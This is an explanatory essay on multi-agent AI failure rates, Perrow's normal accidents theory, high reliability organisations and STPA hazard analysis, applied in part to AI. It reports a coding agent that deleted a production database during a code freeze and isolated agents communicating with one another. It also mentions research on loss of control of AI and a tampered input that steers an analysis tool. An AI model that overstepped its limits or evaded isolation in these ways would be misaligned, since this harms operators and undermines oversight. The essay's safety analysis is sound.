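Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that checked the workers' output. In decentralised teams, the members debated as equals, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct contact between workers. The researchers tested nine models on six kinds of task and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent.

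The table shows how two of these designs changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
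| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Crafting an object has no such natural division, because a single agent can look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. When one team split up this task, the first agent researched the recipe, the second checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Their messages used up budget that they needed for the task.

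The equal budget makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it puts teams at a disadvantage, because a company that can afford more computing might use a team in order to spend more on a hard problem. The independent design is also unusually weak, since nothing compares the agents' answers.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. They don't measure how much more often teams fail. Independent agents failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. When the researchers accounted for other differences between the designs, the amplification figure alone did not significantly predict success.

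They also concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This fits the software and Minecraft tasks, but decentralised teams gained 6% on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The researchers call this ceiling their most robust finding, but the corresponding term in their statistical model is only a "directional pattern" once they allow for having just six kinds of task. They also found that coordination overhead grows with the number of tools, an effect that was clear in four of the tasks but not significant across all six. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarised an earlier version of the study with fewer configurations.

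The case for a coordinator is stronger for particular errors. Single agents left out necessary context in 16% to 25% of cases, and a coordinator reduced this to 8%. But interaction between agents created new errors, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator, 3.2% among agents that debated as equals, and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

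### Risks beyond a single team

A developer can redesign a team of agents, but nobody designs the whole population of agents that different companies and people release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the dangers into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in one another's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate in a way that harms others. The report also lists seven factors that raise these risks. Some, such as network effects and destabilising dynamics, are familiar from the flash crash of 2010. Others are more speculative, such as selection pressures and "emergent agency", in which a group of agents begins to act like a single agent with goals that none of its members has.

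In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) construct two scenarios to identify risks of harm to large parts of society. In the first, AI agents trading energy on a smart grid may all follow one another's trades, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In the second, agents in a welfare system in effect begin to give people social scores, although nobody set out to build a scoring system. The scenarios help show designers what to look for, but they are not evidence that any of this has happened or is likely.

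Most recorded failures are more mundane. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. It also cites studies of agents that overwrote one another's data or acted on outdated data. Engineers knew about these faults long before language models existed. Retries and a check whose result had gone out of date both contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025.

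Well-known incidents often involve only one agent. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had played a part in an AWS disruption in December 2025. Amazon disputed this and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without Amazon's records. But if Kiro did make the change, both explanations could be right, because an agent's bad decision does more damage when the agent has too much access. Either way, this would be an interaction between an agent and the people who set its permissions, so it is weak evidence of how agents affect one another.

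More direct evidence comes from a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to the evaluation organisation METR, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another at scale. Safety calculations that treat agents as independent depend on that isolation.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Many of these failures look like weaknesses of individual models. A better model should follow instructions more closely, ask when something is unclear and notice faulty results. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, more capable models did better in every kind of team. Li and colleagues report that Qwen3 kept its accuracy fairly stable over 100 turns when it reasoned at length before answering, in a test where errors made other models less reliable. Better models may also make some teams unnecessary by letting one agent do the whole job, without handoffs.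 Kim and colleagues cite research that found that the benefits of teams shrank as models improved.

Better models may make fewer errors at each step, but people also tend to give them longer jobs. If each step is 99.9% reliable, a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step job succeeds only about 37% of the time, the same as a 100-step job with 99% reliable steps. If the same better model is used as both worker and checker, the two may make fewer errors but still share most of those that remain.

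The design of the team also affects performance. With the same models, average success at crafting in Minecraft fell from 57% for a single agent to 17% for agents working independently. A more capable coordinator might recognise that the job should not be divided. It would help less in the meeting room case if the user's original request never reached the agent doing the check. That agent could ask about other requirements, and a better model probably would ask more often. But if the agents work for different companies, the one with the missing information may not be allowed to share it.

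## Are accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems inevitable?

Perrow studied the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and came to think that systems with many hidden interactions and little slack would keep having serious accidents unless their basic structure changed. Developers can often make that kind of change to a team of AI agents that keeps failing.

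### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators that removed heat from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor still produces some heat after it shuts down, so backup pumps started. Their water couldn't reach the steam generators because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that indicated the valves were closed.

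Pressure in the cooling system of the Three Mile Island reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The *Report of the President's Commission* on the accident found that the control room's light for this valve showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. NIRS says they did not discover the mistake for two hours and 20 minutes.

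The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by following their training. Emergency pumps were forcing water into the reactor, but no gauge directly showed the water level in the core. The operators could see the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure, and it was rising as if there were too much water. A completely full pressurizer could cause serious damage, so they cut the emergency flow to about half. The core was actually losing water, and over half of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls this the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health.

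In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures in the Three Mile Island accident. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. From this case he argues more generally that parts and people will sometimes fail, and that in a complex system small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for. Operators then mistake the unfamiliar combination for a familiar problem and may respond wrongly. Tight coupling leaves them little time to discover the mistake. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other firms' designs. Adding safeguards doesn't solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail or mislead.

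*High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the dispute that followed, quotes Perrow's verdict: ["The system caused the accident, not the operators."]

His account is weak where it claims that nobody could have foreseen the combination. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, then warned colleagues about the operators' mistake, but the company did not alert other plants until after Three Mile Island.

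Perrow knew about these warnings but argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that they stood out only in hindsight. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and no operator could remember them all. When the manufacturer did send out new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be revised. This is a good argument against blaming individuals but a weaker one for inevitability, since a light connected to the valve itself would have helped the operators whether or not they remembered any memo.

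### The grid and the problem of control

Perrow sorted systems into a grid by interactive complexity and tight coupling. He called systems with few hidden interactions "linear". The table gives some of his examples and the kind of control his argument implies for each group.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport: central control | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft: both central and local control |
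| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices: either | Universities, research firms: local control |

Tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is also complex, it needs local control, because only the people working with the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of control, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible to combine. Operators who must wait for orders lose time, and the orders may be based on a misunderstanding of what is happening, but operators who act on their own may upset a part of the plant they can't see.

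Perrow concluded that society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. The last option implies that even he thought people could lower the risk by changing a system's structure.

### The case for high reliability

From the late 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied what they called high reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with few accidents. These included US air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes and then criticises their findings.

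An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. The crew therefore seems to combine central control on ordinary days with local control when something goes wrong, which Perrow thought nearly impossible. Such organisations also train constantly, look for small problems before they grow, and distrust simple explanations. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem decides what to do, regardless of rank.

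If this account is right, Perrow's grid leaves out an important factor, which is that experienced people can notice a combination of failures the designers missed and improvise a response. How often a complex system has accidents would then depend on training and habits as well as on the system's structure. The record of these organisations makes the theory hard to dismiss, because a carrier's flight deck seems to leave at least as little room for error as many of the systems in Perrow's most dangerous group.

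### What near misses prove

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. Early-warning satellites, bombers on airborne alert and command posts formed a closely connected network. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) cites Sagan's work as evidence that small technical faults or human errors could spread through this network and cause major false alarms.

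Sagan found that high reliability theory explained these events less well. According to Perrow, the organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made things worse. They also had interests that competed with safety, such as meeting production targets. This challenges the core of high reliability theory, because an organisation can't learn to be safe if its members have reasons to hide or explain away what went wrong.

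Sagan also argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. An extra safeguard can share the weaknesses of the one it backs up, and it can also act when it shouldn't. Suppose a warning sensor misses one attack in 100 and gives one false alarm a year. With two such sensors, working independently and each able to raise the alarm, the chance of missing an attack falls to one in 10,000, but false alarms rise to two a year. If a false alarm could start a nuclear war, the second sensor may not be worth having.

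Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can draw opposite conclusions from Sagan's near misses. Either the United States was lucky, or its defences were good enough to stop every error in time. No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years, but that record can't settle the matter. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, the chance of 60 years without one would be

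0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%.

Most people would consider a 1% yearly chance far too high, yet it would be more likely than not to produce a perfect record.

Perrow makes a similar point about chemical plants. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government found that 17 releases at American plants over 20 years could have been as deadly. None was as deadly because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. A low death toll may therefore reflect where and when accidents happened more than how well the plants prevented them.

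### Leveson's criticism of both sides

Leveson and colleagues think both theories confuse reliability with safety. Perrow defines accidents as starting with a failure, and high reliability researchers assume that an organisation is safe if its people and parts perform reliably. Neither view covers a case like Mars Polar Lander, where the parts did what their specifications required. The confusion also explains why both sides argue so much about redundancy, which does little to protect against design flaws. The Chernobyl accident happened even though the calculated average time between failures for reactors of that design was 10,000 years.

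They also dispute Perrow's grid because it puts each industry in a single place, although engineers can design two plants in the same industry very differently. Perrow lists space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but they say spacecraft designers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs. He may have been misled by American nuclear power, where one basic reactor design dominated for political reasons.

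Air traffic control shows how much designers can control a system's complexity and coupling. It divides the sky into sectors that barely affect one another, limits how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Perrow himself says that new separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling. Leveson and colleagues conclude that air traffic control is safe because engineers removed the dangerous interactions, so its safety isn't evidence that good staff can manage a complex, tightly coupled system.

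They make the same objection to the aircraft carrier studies. High reliability researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could postpone flights in bad weather and send aircraft elsewhere. A sailor can call off a landing without knowing what the whole system is doing, because there is usually little other traffic and the aircraft can fly around again. At a busy airport, calling off a landing can be dangerous. Pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft they could not have known about, which were taking off from a crossing runway.

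Researchers who choose organisations for their good safety records can describe what those organisations have in common, but they can't tell whether it caused the good records unless they also look at organisations that did the same things and had accidents. The organisations in these studies also had unusual advantages that a company racing to sell a new product lacks. They understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety was close to being their main purpose.

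Leveson and colleagues say that the best ways of making a system safer often make it simpler. A factory can replace a toxic chemical with a harmless one, or fit cables with connectors that can't be plugged into the wrong socket. Neither measure adds an alarm or backup that could itself fail. Leveson and colleagues accept that simpler and more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which is why engineers don't always use them.

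Their argument that Perrow's grid predicts accidents badly is less convincing, because it compares total accident rates, while Perrow's theory concerns only system accidents, which he considers rare everywhere. They note that mining and some manufacturing have high accident rates despite their low positions on the grid, and that aircraft have low rates despite a high position. Perrow, however, expects linear industries to have many accidents caused by the failure of single parts. A fair test would first sort the accidents by type.

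Their confidence in separation is also only partly justified. They list TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, among the devices that keep aircraft apart, but it contributed to the mid-air collision at Überlingen.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Much of this dispute depends on what "inevitable" means. The weak claim is a matter of arithmetic. If 1,000 systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident every year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is

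1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(1,000 × 10) ≈ 63%.

With enough systems and enough years, an accident becomes likely for any technology that can fail, including dams and staircases. Engineers can still make accidents much rarer. If 1,000 systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is about 63%. Reducing the yearly chance to 1 in 100,000 lowers that figure to about 10%. It returns to 63% if the number of systems then grows to 10,000, so a technology can become ten times safer and still cause as many accidents as before.

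The strong claim is that a system's structure sets a floor under the risk. Write the yearly chance of an accident as

*p* = *f* + *a*,

where *a* is the part that better training, equipment and management can remove, and *f* is the part that comes from complexity and coupling. The weak claim needs only *p* to be above zero. The strong claim is that *f* is above zero too, and large enough to matter. A US health agency's summary of *Normal Accidents* states it plainly: a major accident becomes more likely over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety".

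Perrow's writing supports both readings. In 1981 he wrote that normal accidents "cannot be prevented", but also that training and backup systems help prevent accidents. He later suggested that engineers might eventually make nuclear plants highly reliable by making them more linear or more loosely coupled. On this reading, people can lower *f* by rebuilding the system, but not by running the same system more carefully. Leveson and colleagues take a similar view, though they are much more hopeful about how often engineers will succeed.

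No safety record can completely refute the strong claim. If accidents become rarer, the floor *f* can't be higher than the current rate, but it could still be above zero. The claim becomes testable only if someone says how large *f* is, or shows that accident rates stop falling in complex, tightly coupled systems but keep falling elsewhere.

### Testing the strong claim

In 1981 Perrow predicted about 16 serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power over the next five years, after counting at least 16 before Three Mile Island. He estimated that the reactors operating or due to open would run for a combined 400 years in that period, which meant one event every 25 reactor-years. The forecast is hard to check because "near accident" could mean almost anything. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant.

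A study of oil refineries and petrochemical plants came closer to a proper test. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker developed a way to measure complexity and coupling at individual plants, which answers one of the objections to Perrow's grid. Perrow says their results support and even extend his theory, though he is not a neutral judge.

Even a strong link between complexity and accidents would not settle whether accidents are inevitable. A more complex refinery also tends to have more equipment that can break and more material that can leak, so researchers would need to separate these effects from those of hidden interactions. Leveson and colleagues also agree that complexity raises the risk. To show that the accident rate cannot fall below some minimum, a study would have to follow complex plants that kept improving their training and maintenance, and find that their accident rate stopped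 falling.

Aviation is the best evidence against a high minimum accident rate. Perrow lists aircraft among complex, tightly coupled systems, but acknowledges that their accident rate has fallen and that commercial flying is safer than being at home. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* gives part of the credit to investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, who look for lessons in every crash. High reliability theory predicts this kind of learning. Perrow nevertheless expected the growth in air travel to "guarantee" catastrophic accidents every month, most of them preventable. This is the weak claim, since the number of accidents depends on the number of flights as well as the risk of each one.

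Defenders of the strong claim can reply that aviation became safer because its structure changed. Perrow notes that jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and that air traffic control became more loosely coupled. But cockpit automation has added new interactions, including those behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Nobody seems to have measured whether flying has become more or less complex overall, so we can't tell from the falling accident rate how much of the improvement came from structural changes and how much from learning.

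Nearly every test has this measurement problem. In a footnote to his book, quoted by Leveson and colleagues, Perrow admits that he may have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they had accidents. If so, his grid would fit the accident record even if the theory were wrong. He suggested testing it on systems he had not already examined. Leveson and colleagues add that complexity and coupling aren't independent, because the more a system's parts depend on one another, the more ways they have to interact.

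Before 2000, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that the date change would cause failures that spread from one system to the next. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated. Perrow credited the huge repair effort, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He came to see his theory as being about single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely connected to the systems around them.

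### Applying the theory to AI

Maas, a legal scholar, argues that AI fits Perrow's description well. Many AI systems are too opaque for their operators to predict, and some act too fast for anyone to stop them. Their developers also have goals that compete with safety, especially in markets and war. He adds that AI may be harder to learn from than older technology, because operators may not recognise a near miss. A pilot knows when two aircraft have almost collided, but it is less clear what counts as a near miss when a model gives a good answer for a bad reason.

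Maas allows for exceptions. When an algorithm advises a court on a sentence, the court moves slowly enough for people to spot mistakes. Where all the companies in an industry want safe operation, as in healthcare or transport, they may share what they learn. Yet he also calls normal accidents in AI an "inevitability", based on comparisons with past accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns. These cases show that automated systems can fail in this way, but not how often AI systems will. Maas describes his proposals for preventing such failures as "largely speculative".

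In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged the AI of the time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, and they expected coupling to tighten. They also added two risk factors. AI is easy to obtain, so far more people can run it than can run a reactor. It is also incomplete, meaning that developers release it knowing that it works only some of the time.

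Companies have since connected language models to tools and to one another, so the prediction about coupling looks sound. But not all of these connections are tight. If a coding agent's changes wait a day for review, there is slack between the agent and the product. Bianchi and colleagues recommend adding such slack deliberately, for example with a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. This will help only if the user thinks about the action before confirming it.

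The two papers disagree about how tightly coupled AI is, and neither measures it. Bianchi and colleagues support their view of complexity partly with the 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the language model GPT-3. The parameter count shows how hard one component is to understand, but Perrow's complexity is about how components affect one another. A huge model that only sorts holiday photos could therefore belong to a simple system, while a few short programs that affect one another's prices could form a complex one.

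Bianchi and colleagues also say that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had described, and Maas lists the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the accidents that researchers have explained with the theory. Perrow did not count either as a normal accident, because he thought people at several levels had made large, avoidable mistakes. If writers count any disaster with several causes as a normal accident, the theory will seem to explain almost any accident, including those that better management could have prevented.

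Kroll and colleagues use past disasters to argue against fatalism. They say people failed to act on known hazards because of deadlines, incentives and cultures that punished those who reported bad news. They recommend several habits of high reliability organisations, but warn managers that they can't install a culture like an operating system. Critics won't prevent an accident if nobody has to listen to them.

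Their most practical example comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. These teams agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the team can delay new features until the service is stable again. Managers can overrule this, but the process makes it difficult. Error budgets show that a software company can bind itself to a limit despite pressure to release products. However, they were designed for reliability, and accepting a certain amount of failure is a poor model where a single failure could kill someone.

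Kroll and colleagues chose their cases from known disasters, so it is hard to tell which of the conditions they describe were dangerous. Many organisations rush their work and discourage bad news without having a catastrophe. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators, who find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them without checking the plants where A and B did no harm. Researchers studying AI could avoid this problem by rating many systems for complexity and coupling when they are first deployed, and then recording which of them fail.

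## How can dangerous interactions be found in advance?

Rating a system for complexity and coupling may show that it is likely to contain dangerous interactions, but does not identify them. To find them before an accident, engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a design could cause harm. They can also search a mathematical model of the design for conflicts, or test the real system.

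### Analysis part by part

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects up to the whole system. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts with an accident and works back through its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or", until only basic events are left.

FMEA and fault trees are both good at finding dangerous failures of single parts. FMEA also helps engineers decide which failures to deal with first, by scoring each from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection and multiplying the scores. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of 125. An attacker posing as a sensor scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, with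 the same severity, so a low score does not mean that a failure would be harmless. Fault trees show the smallest combinations of events that cause an accident. If the events in a combination are random and independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities to find how likely that combination is.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that this approach works only when each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone, and there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. They accept that these conditions held closely enough for older electromechanical machines. As a counterexample, they describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferries were stuck until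 enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device would cover the effects of its failure, but the device caused this problem while it was working.

Probability estimates can also leave out interactions. The manufacturer of a lithium-ion aircraft battery estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves should have directed smoke out of the aircraft, but the malfunction cut off their power.

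### Accidents as a failure of control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, safety means keeping a system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands and receives feedback. It chooses its commands using a process model, its internal picture of the system's current state. An accident happens when this control is inadequate.

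Thomas (2024) describes the loss of Mars Polar Lander in terms of an unsafe command and a wrong process model. The software commanded the engines to shut off in the air because a false touchdown signal had caused its process model to represent the lander as already on the ground. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the same terms to look for such problems in a design before anyone builds it.

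### STPA on an invented train

Suppose one team builds the door controller for a new train and another builds the traction controller, which powers the motors. At each station the driver releases the doors, and passengers can then open them with a button. When the driver presses "close", the doors shut, but the door controller lets latecomers reopen them while the train is stationary. It treats the train as stationary until the wheels reach 3 km/h, because the speed sensors are unreliable below that. The traction controller checks that the doors are closed when the driver asks for power, but does not check again until the next stop, because loose door contacts on an earlier train kept cutting the power between stations.

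The first step in STPA is to name the losses that people want to prevent, which here are deaths or injuries (L1) and long delays (L2). The analyst then lists the hazards, states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

- H1: the train moves while a door is open (L1).
- H2: a door opens away from a platform when there is no emergency (L1).
- H3: passengers are stuck on a stationary train (L1, L2).

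None of these hazard descriptions includes a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing hazards such as "brake failure", because naming a cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the train must not move while a door is open".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. The driver is at the top and sends "release" and "close" to the door controller, and "power" and "brake" to the traction controller. The door motors and the train's motors and brakes are below the controllers. Sensors report the wheel speed to both controllers. The door controller sends a "doors closed" signal to the traction controller and to a light in the driver's cab. No arrow runs from the traction controller to the door controller, so the door controller can't detect that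 the train is leaving until the wheels reach 3 km/h.

In the third step, the analyst checks each command against four ways it could be unsafe, a list that Leveson and Thomas call provably complete. The table shows this check for two commands.

| | Door controller: "open" | Traction controller: "power" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Doors stay shut at a platform (H3) | Train stays in a tunnel (H3) |
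| Given | Doors open between stations without an emergency (H2) | Power goes on while a bag holds a door open (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | A door opens after the train has begun to leave (H1) | Power goes on before the doors finish closing (H1) |
| Wrong duration | The command ends before the doors are wide enough to use (H3) | Power stays on after a door has reopened (H1) |

Each entry also becomes a constraint on one controller. For example, the traction controller must cut the power if a door reopens.

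The fourth step is to work backwards from each unsafe command to a scenario that explains it. The door controller could open a door on a departing train because it treats the train as stationary below 3 km/h. The traction controller could keep the power on because it checked the doors before one of them reopened. In the combined scenario, the driver closes the doors, sees the light and asks for power. As the train starts to roll, a latecomer presses the button, the door opens, and the train keeps accelerating.

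If the train gains 0.8 metres per second every second, it reaches 3 km/h in about a second. If someone presses the button then and the door takes three seconds to open, the train will be moving at about 12 km/h by the time the door is open, even though both controllers have met their specifications.

In another scenario, a sensor reading is correct but misleading. When a train brakes on wet rails, its wheels can lock while it slides. The sensors accurately report that the wheels have stopped, so the door controller would let a driver in a hurry release the doors while the train is still moving. Leveson and Thomas give the same warning about aircraft wheels. STPA also covers broken parts, because analysts consider correct commands that the machine doesn't carry out, for example when a relay sticks.

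The traction controller could check the doors continuously, but then a loose contact could again stop the train in a tunnel (H3). It might be better for the traction controller to signal the door controller to lock the doors before the power goes on, which would add the missing arrow. The analyst would then have to repeat the analysis for the new design, because the lock could also trap people who need to get out.

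An engineer could put the latecomer into a fault tree, but only after thinking of the scenario. STPA's questions make the engineer more likely to think of it, but don't guarantee it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners can get stuck at this step and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

### Does STPA find more hazards?

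Leveson, who created STPA, and Thomas, who teaches it, say that in every comparison the method found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Two studies by other researchers support only part of this claim.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, or TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote.

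| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The students listed the most requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but each average comes from only three group reports, and most of the students had little experience with safety analysis. The shares also add up to 100%, so either no two groups working on the same system listed the same requirement, or the total counts duplicates more than once. The total includes only requirements the students wrote down, so the experiment cannot show what share of the real dangers any method finds.

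Sulaman and colleagues had one person analyse the car's collision-avoidance system with FMEA and compared the results with another person's earlier STPA analysis. The FMEA analyst found 21 hazards and the STPA analyst 22. Because some of the STPA hazards were broader, 11 of them matched 13 from FMEA. Counting the matches as 11 hazards, the two analysts found 30 in all, of which 11 were found only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA. (A diagram in the paper gives 9 found only with STPA, but the full list supports 11.) The two analyses took about the same time.

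Only the STPA analyst noticed that the car might brake unnecessarily, and only the FMEA analyst noticed that switching between automatic and manual braking might fail, a danger that tied for the highest risk score. The FMEA finding contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. It also shows that FMEA can reveal problems between modes if the analyst lists switching as a function.

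Each method had one analyst, so the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, while the STPA analyst had at most five years in the field. Still, either method alone would have missed at least 8 of the 30 hazards, which is a good reason to use both on a dangerous system.

A better test would be to give several teams the design of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some cases like this, only STPA found the cause. However, they deliberately left references out of their handbook, and they direct readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons.

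### Applications to AI

Analysts can apply STPA to the commands and feedback around an AI model without understanding how the model works inside. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to study how people might lose control of advanced AI and identifies eight hazards. One is that a deployed model's safeguards do not match its actual capabilities or autonomy. Each safeguard might still pass its tests if developers designed the safeguard and the tests for a weaker model.

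The losses can also be non-physical, such as the loss of fairness or reputation in *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems for ethical problems. Kroll and colleagues describe a relevant case, although nobody had used STPA on it. A healthcare model allocated care to high-risk patients, using past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the US had lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that this measure would cause it. As with the locked wheels on the train, the cost data could be accurate and still be misleading.

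*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. The analysis covers the model, the software that validates its output, the gate that releases reports, and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report being emailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors, and a tampered system description steering the analysis. The paper notes that these flaws are in the tool around the model, so replacing the model would not remove them.

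DeepSTPA extends STPA to cover the development of machine-learning systems as well as their operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that DeepSTPA identified more hazards than ordinary STPA but took longer. The method's designers made this comparison themselves, and finding more hazards is not evidence of fewer accidents.

The third step is harder with AI agents. The train has a handful of commands, but an agent that can write and run any program has no fixed list. Analysts have to group its actions under headings such as "changes a file", and the same heading may cover both harmless and dangerous changes.

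### Searching for mode confusion

STPA relies on people to think of scenarios. If engineers can describe a design as a finite set of states, a program called a model checker can explore every state the design can reach. John Rushby and, in separate work, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann used this idea to look for mode confusion. This search requires one model of the machine and another of what the user thinks the machine does. The program applies the same actions to both models and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

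On the invented train, suppose the driver thinks that "close" also locks the doors.

| Action | Actual state | State in the driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver releases the doors | Closed, unlocked | Closed, unlocked |
| Passenger presses the button | Open | Open |
| Driver presses "close" | Closed, unlocked | Closed, locked |
| Latecomer presses the button | Open | Closed, locked |

The models differ after the third action, but the light in the cab shows "doors closed" whether or not the doors are locked, so the driver can discover the mistake only after the fourth. Engineers could fix this by making "close" also lock the doors or by adding an "unlocked" light. The program doesn't need a rule saying that open doors are dangerous, because it searches only for differences between the models, and people then have to decide which differences matter.

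The number of states limits this method. If the train has 32 doors that can each be open or closed, the doors alone have 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Engineers usually simplify, for example by treating all the doors as one, but then the program cannot find a fault that occurs only when one door is open and another is closed. Engineers must also assume a model of the user. They can base it on manuals or interviews, but two drivers may misunderstand the same train in different ways.

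### What testing can and cannot show

Tests run on the real system, so they can reveal interactions that a model leaves out. A hazard analysis can help testers choose what to try. In his dissertation, Abdulkhaleq set out to generate test cases automatically from the results of STPA.

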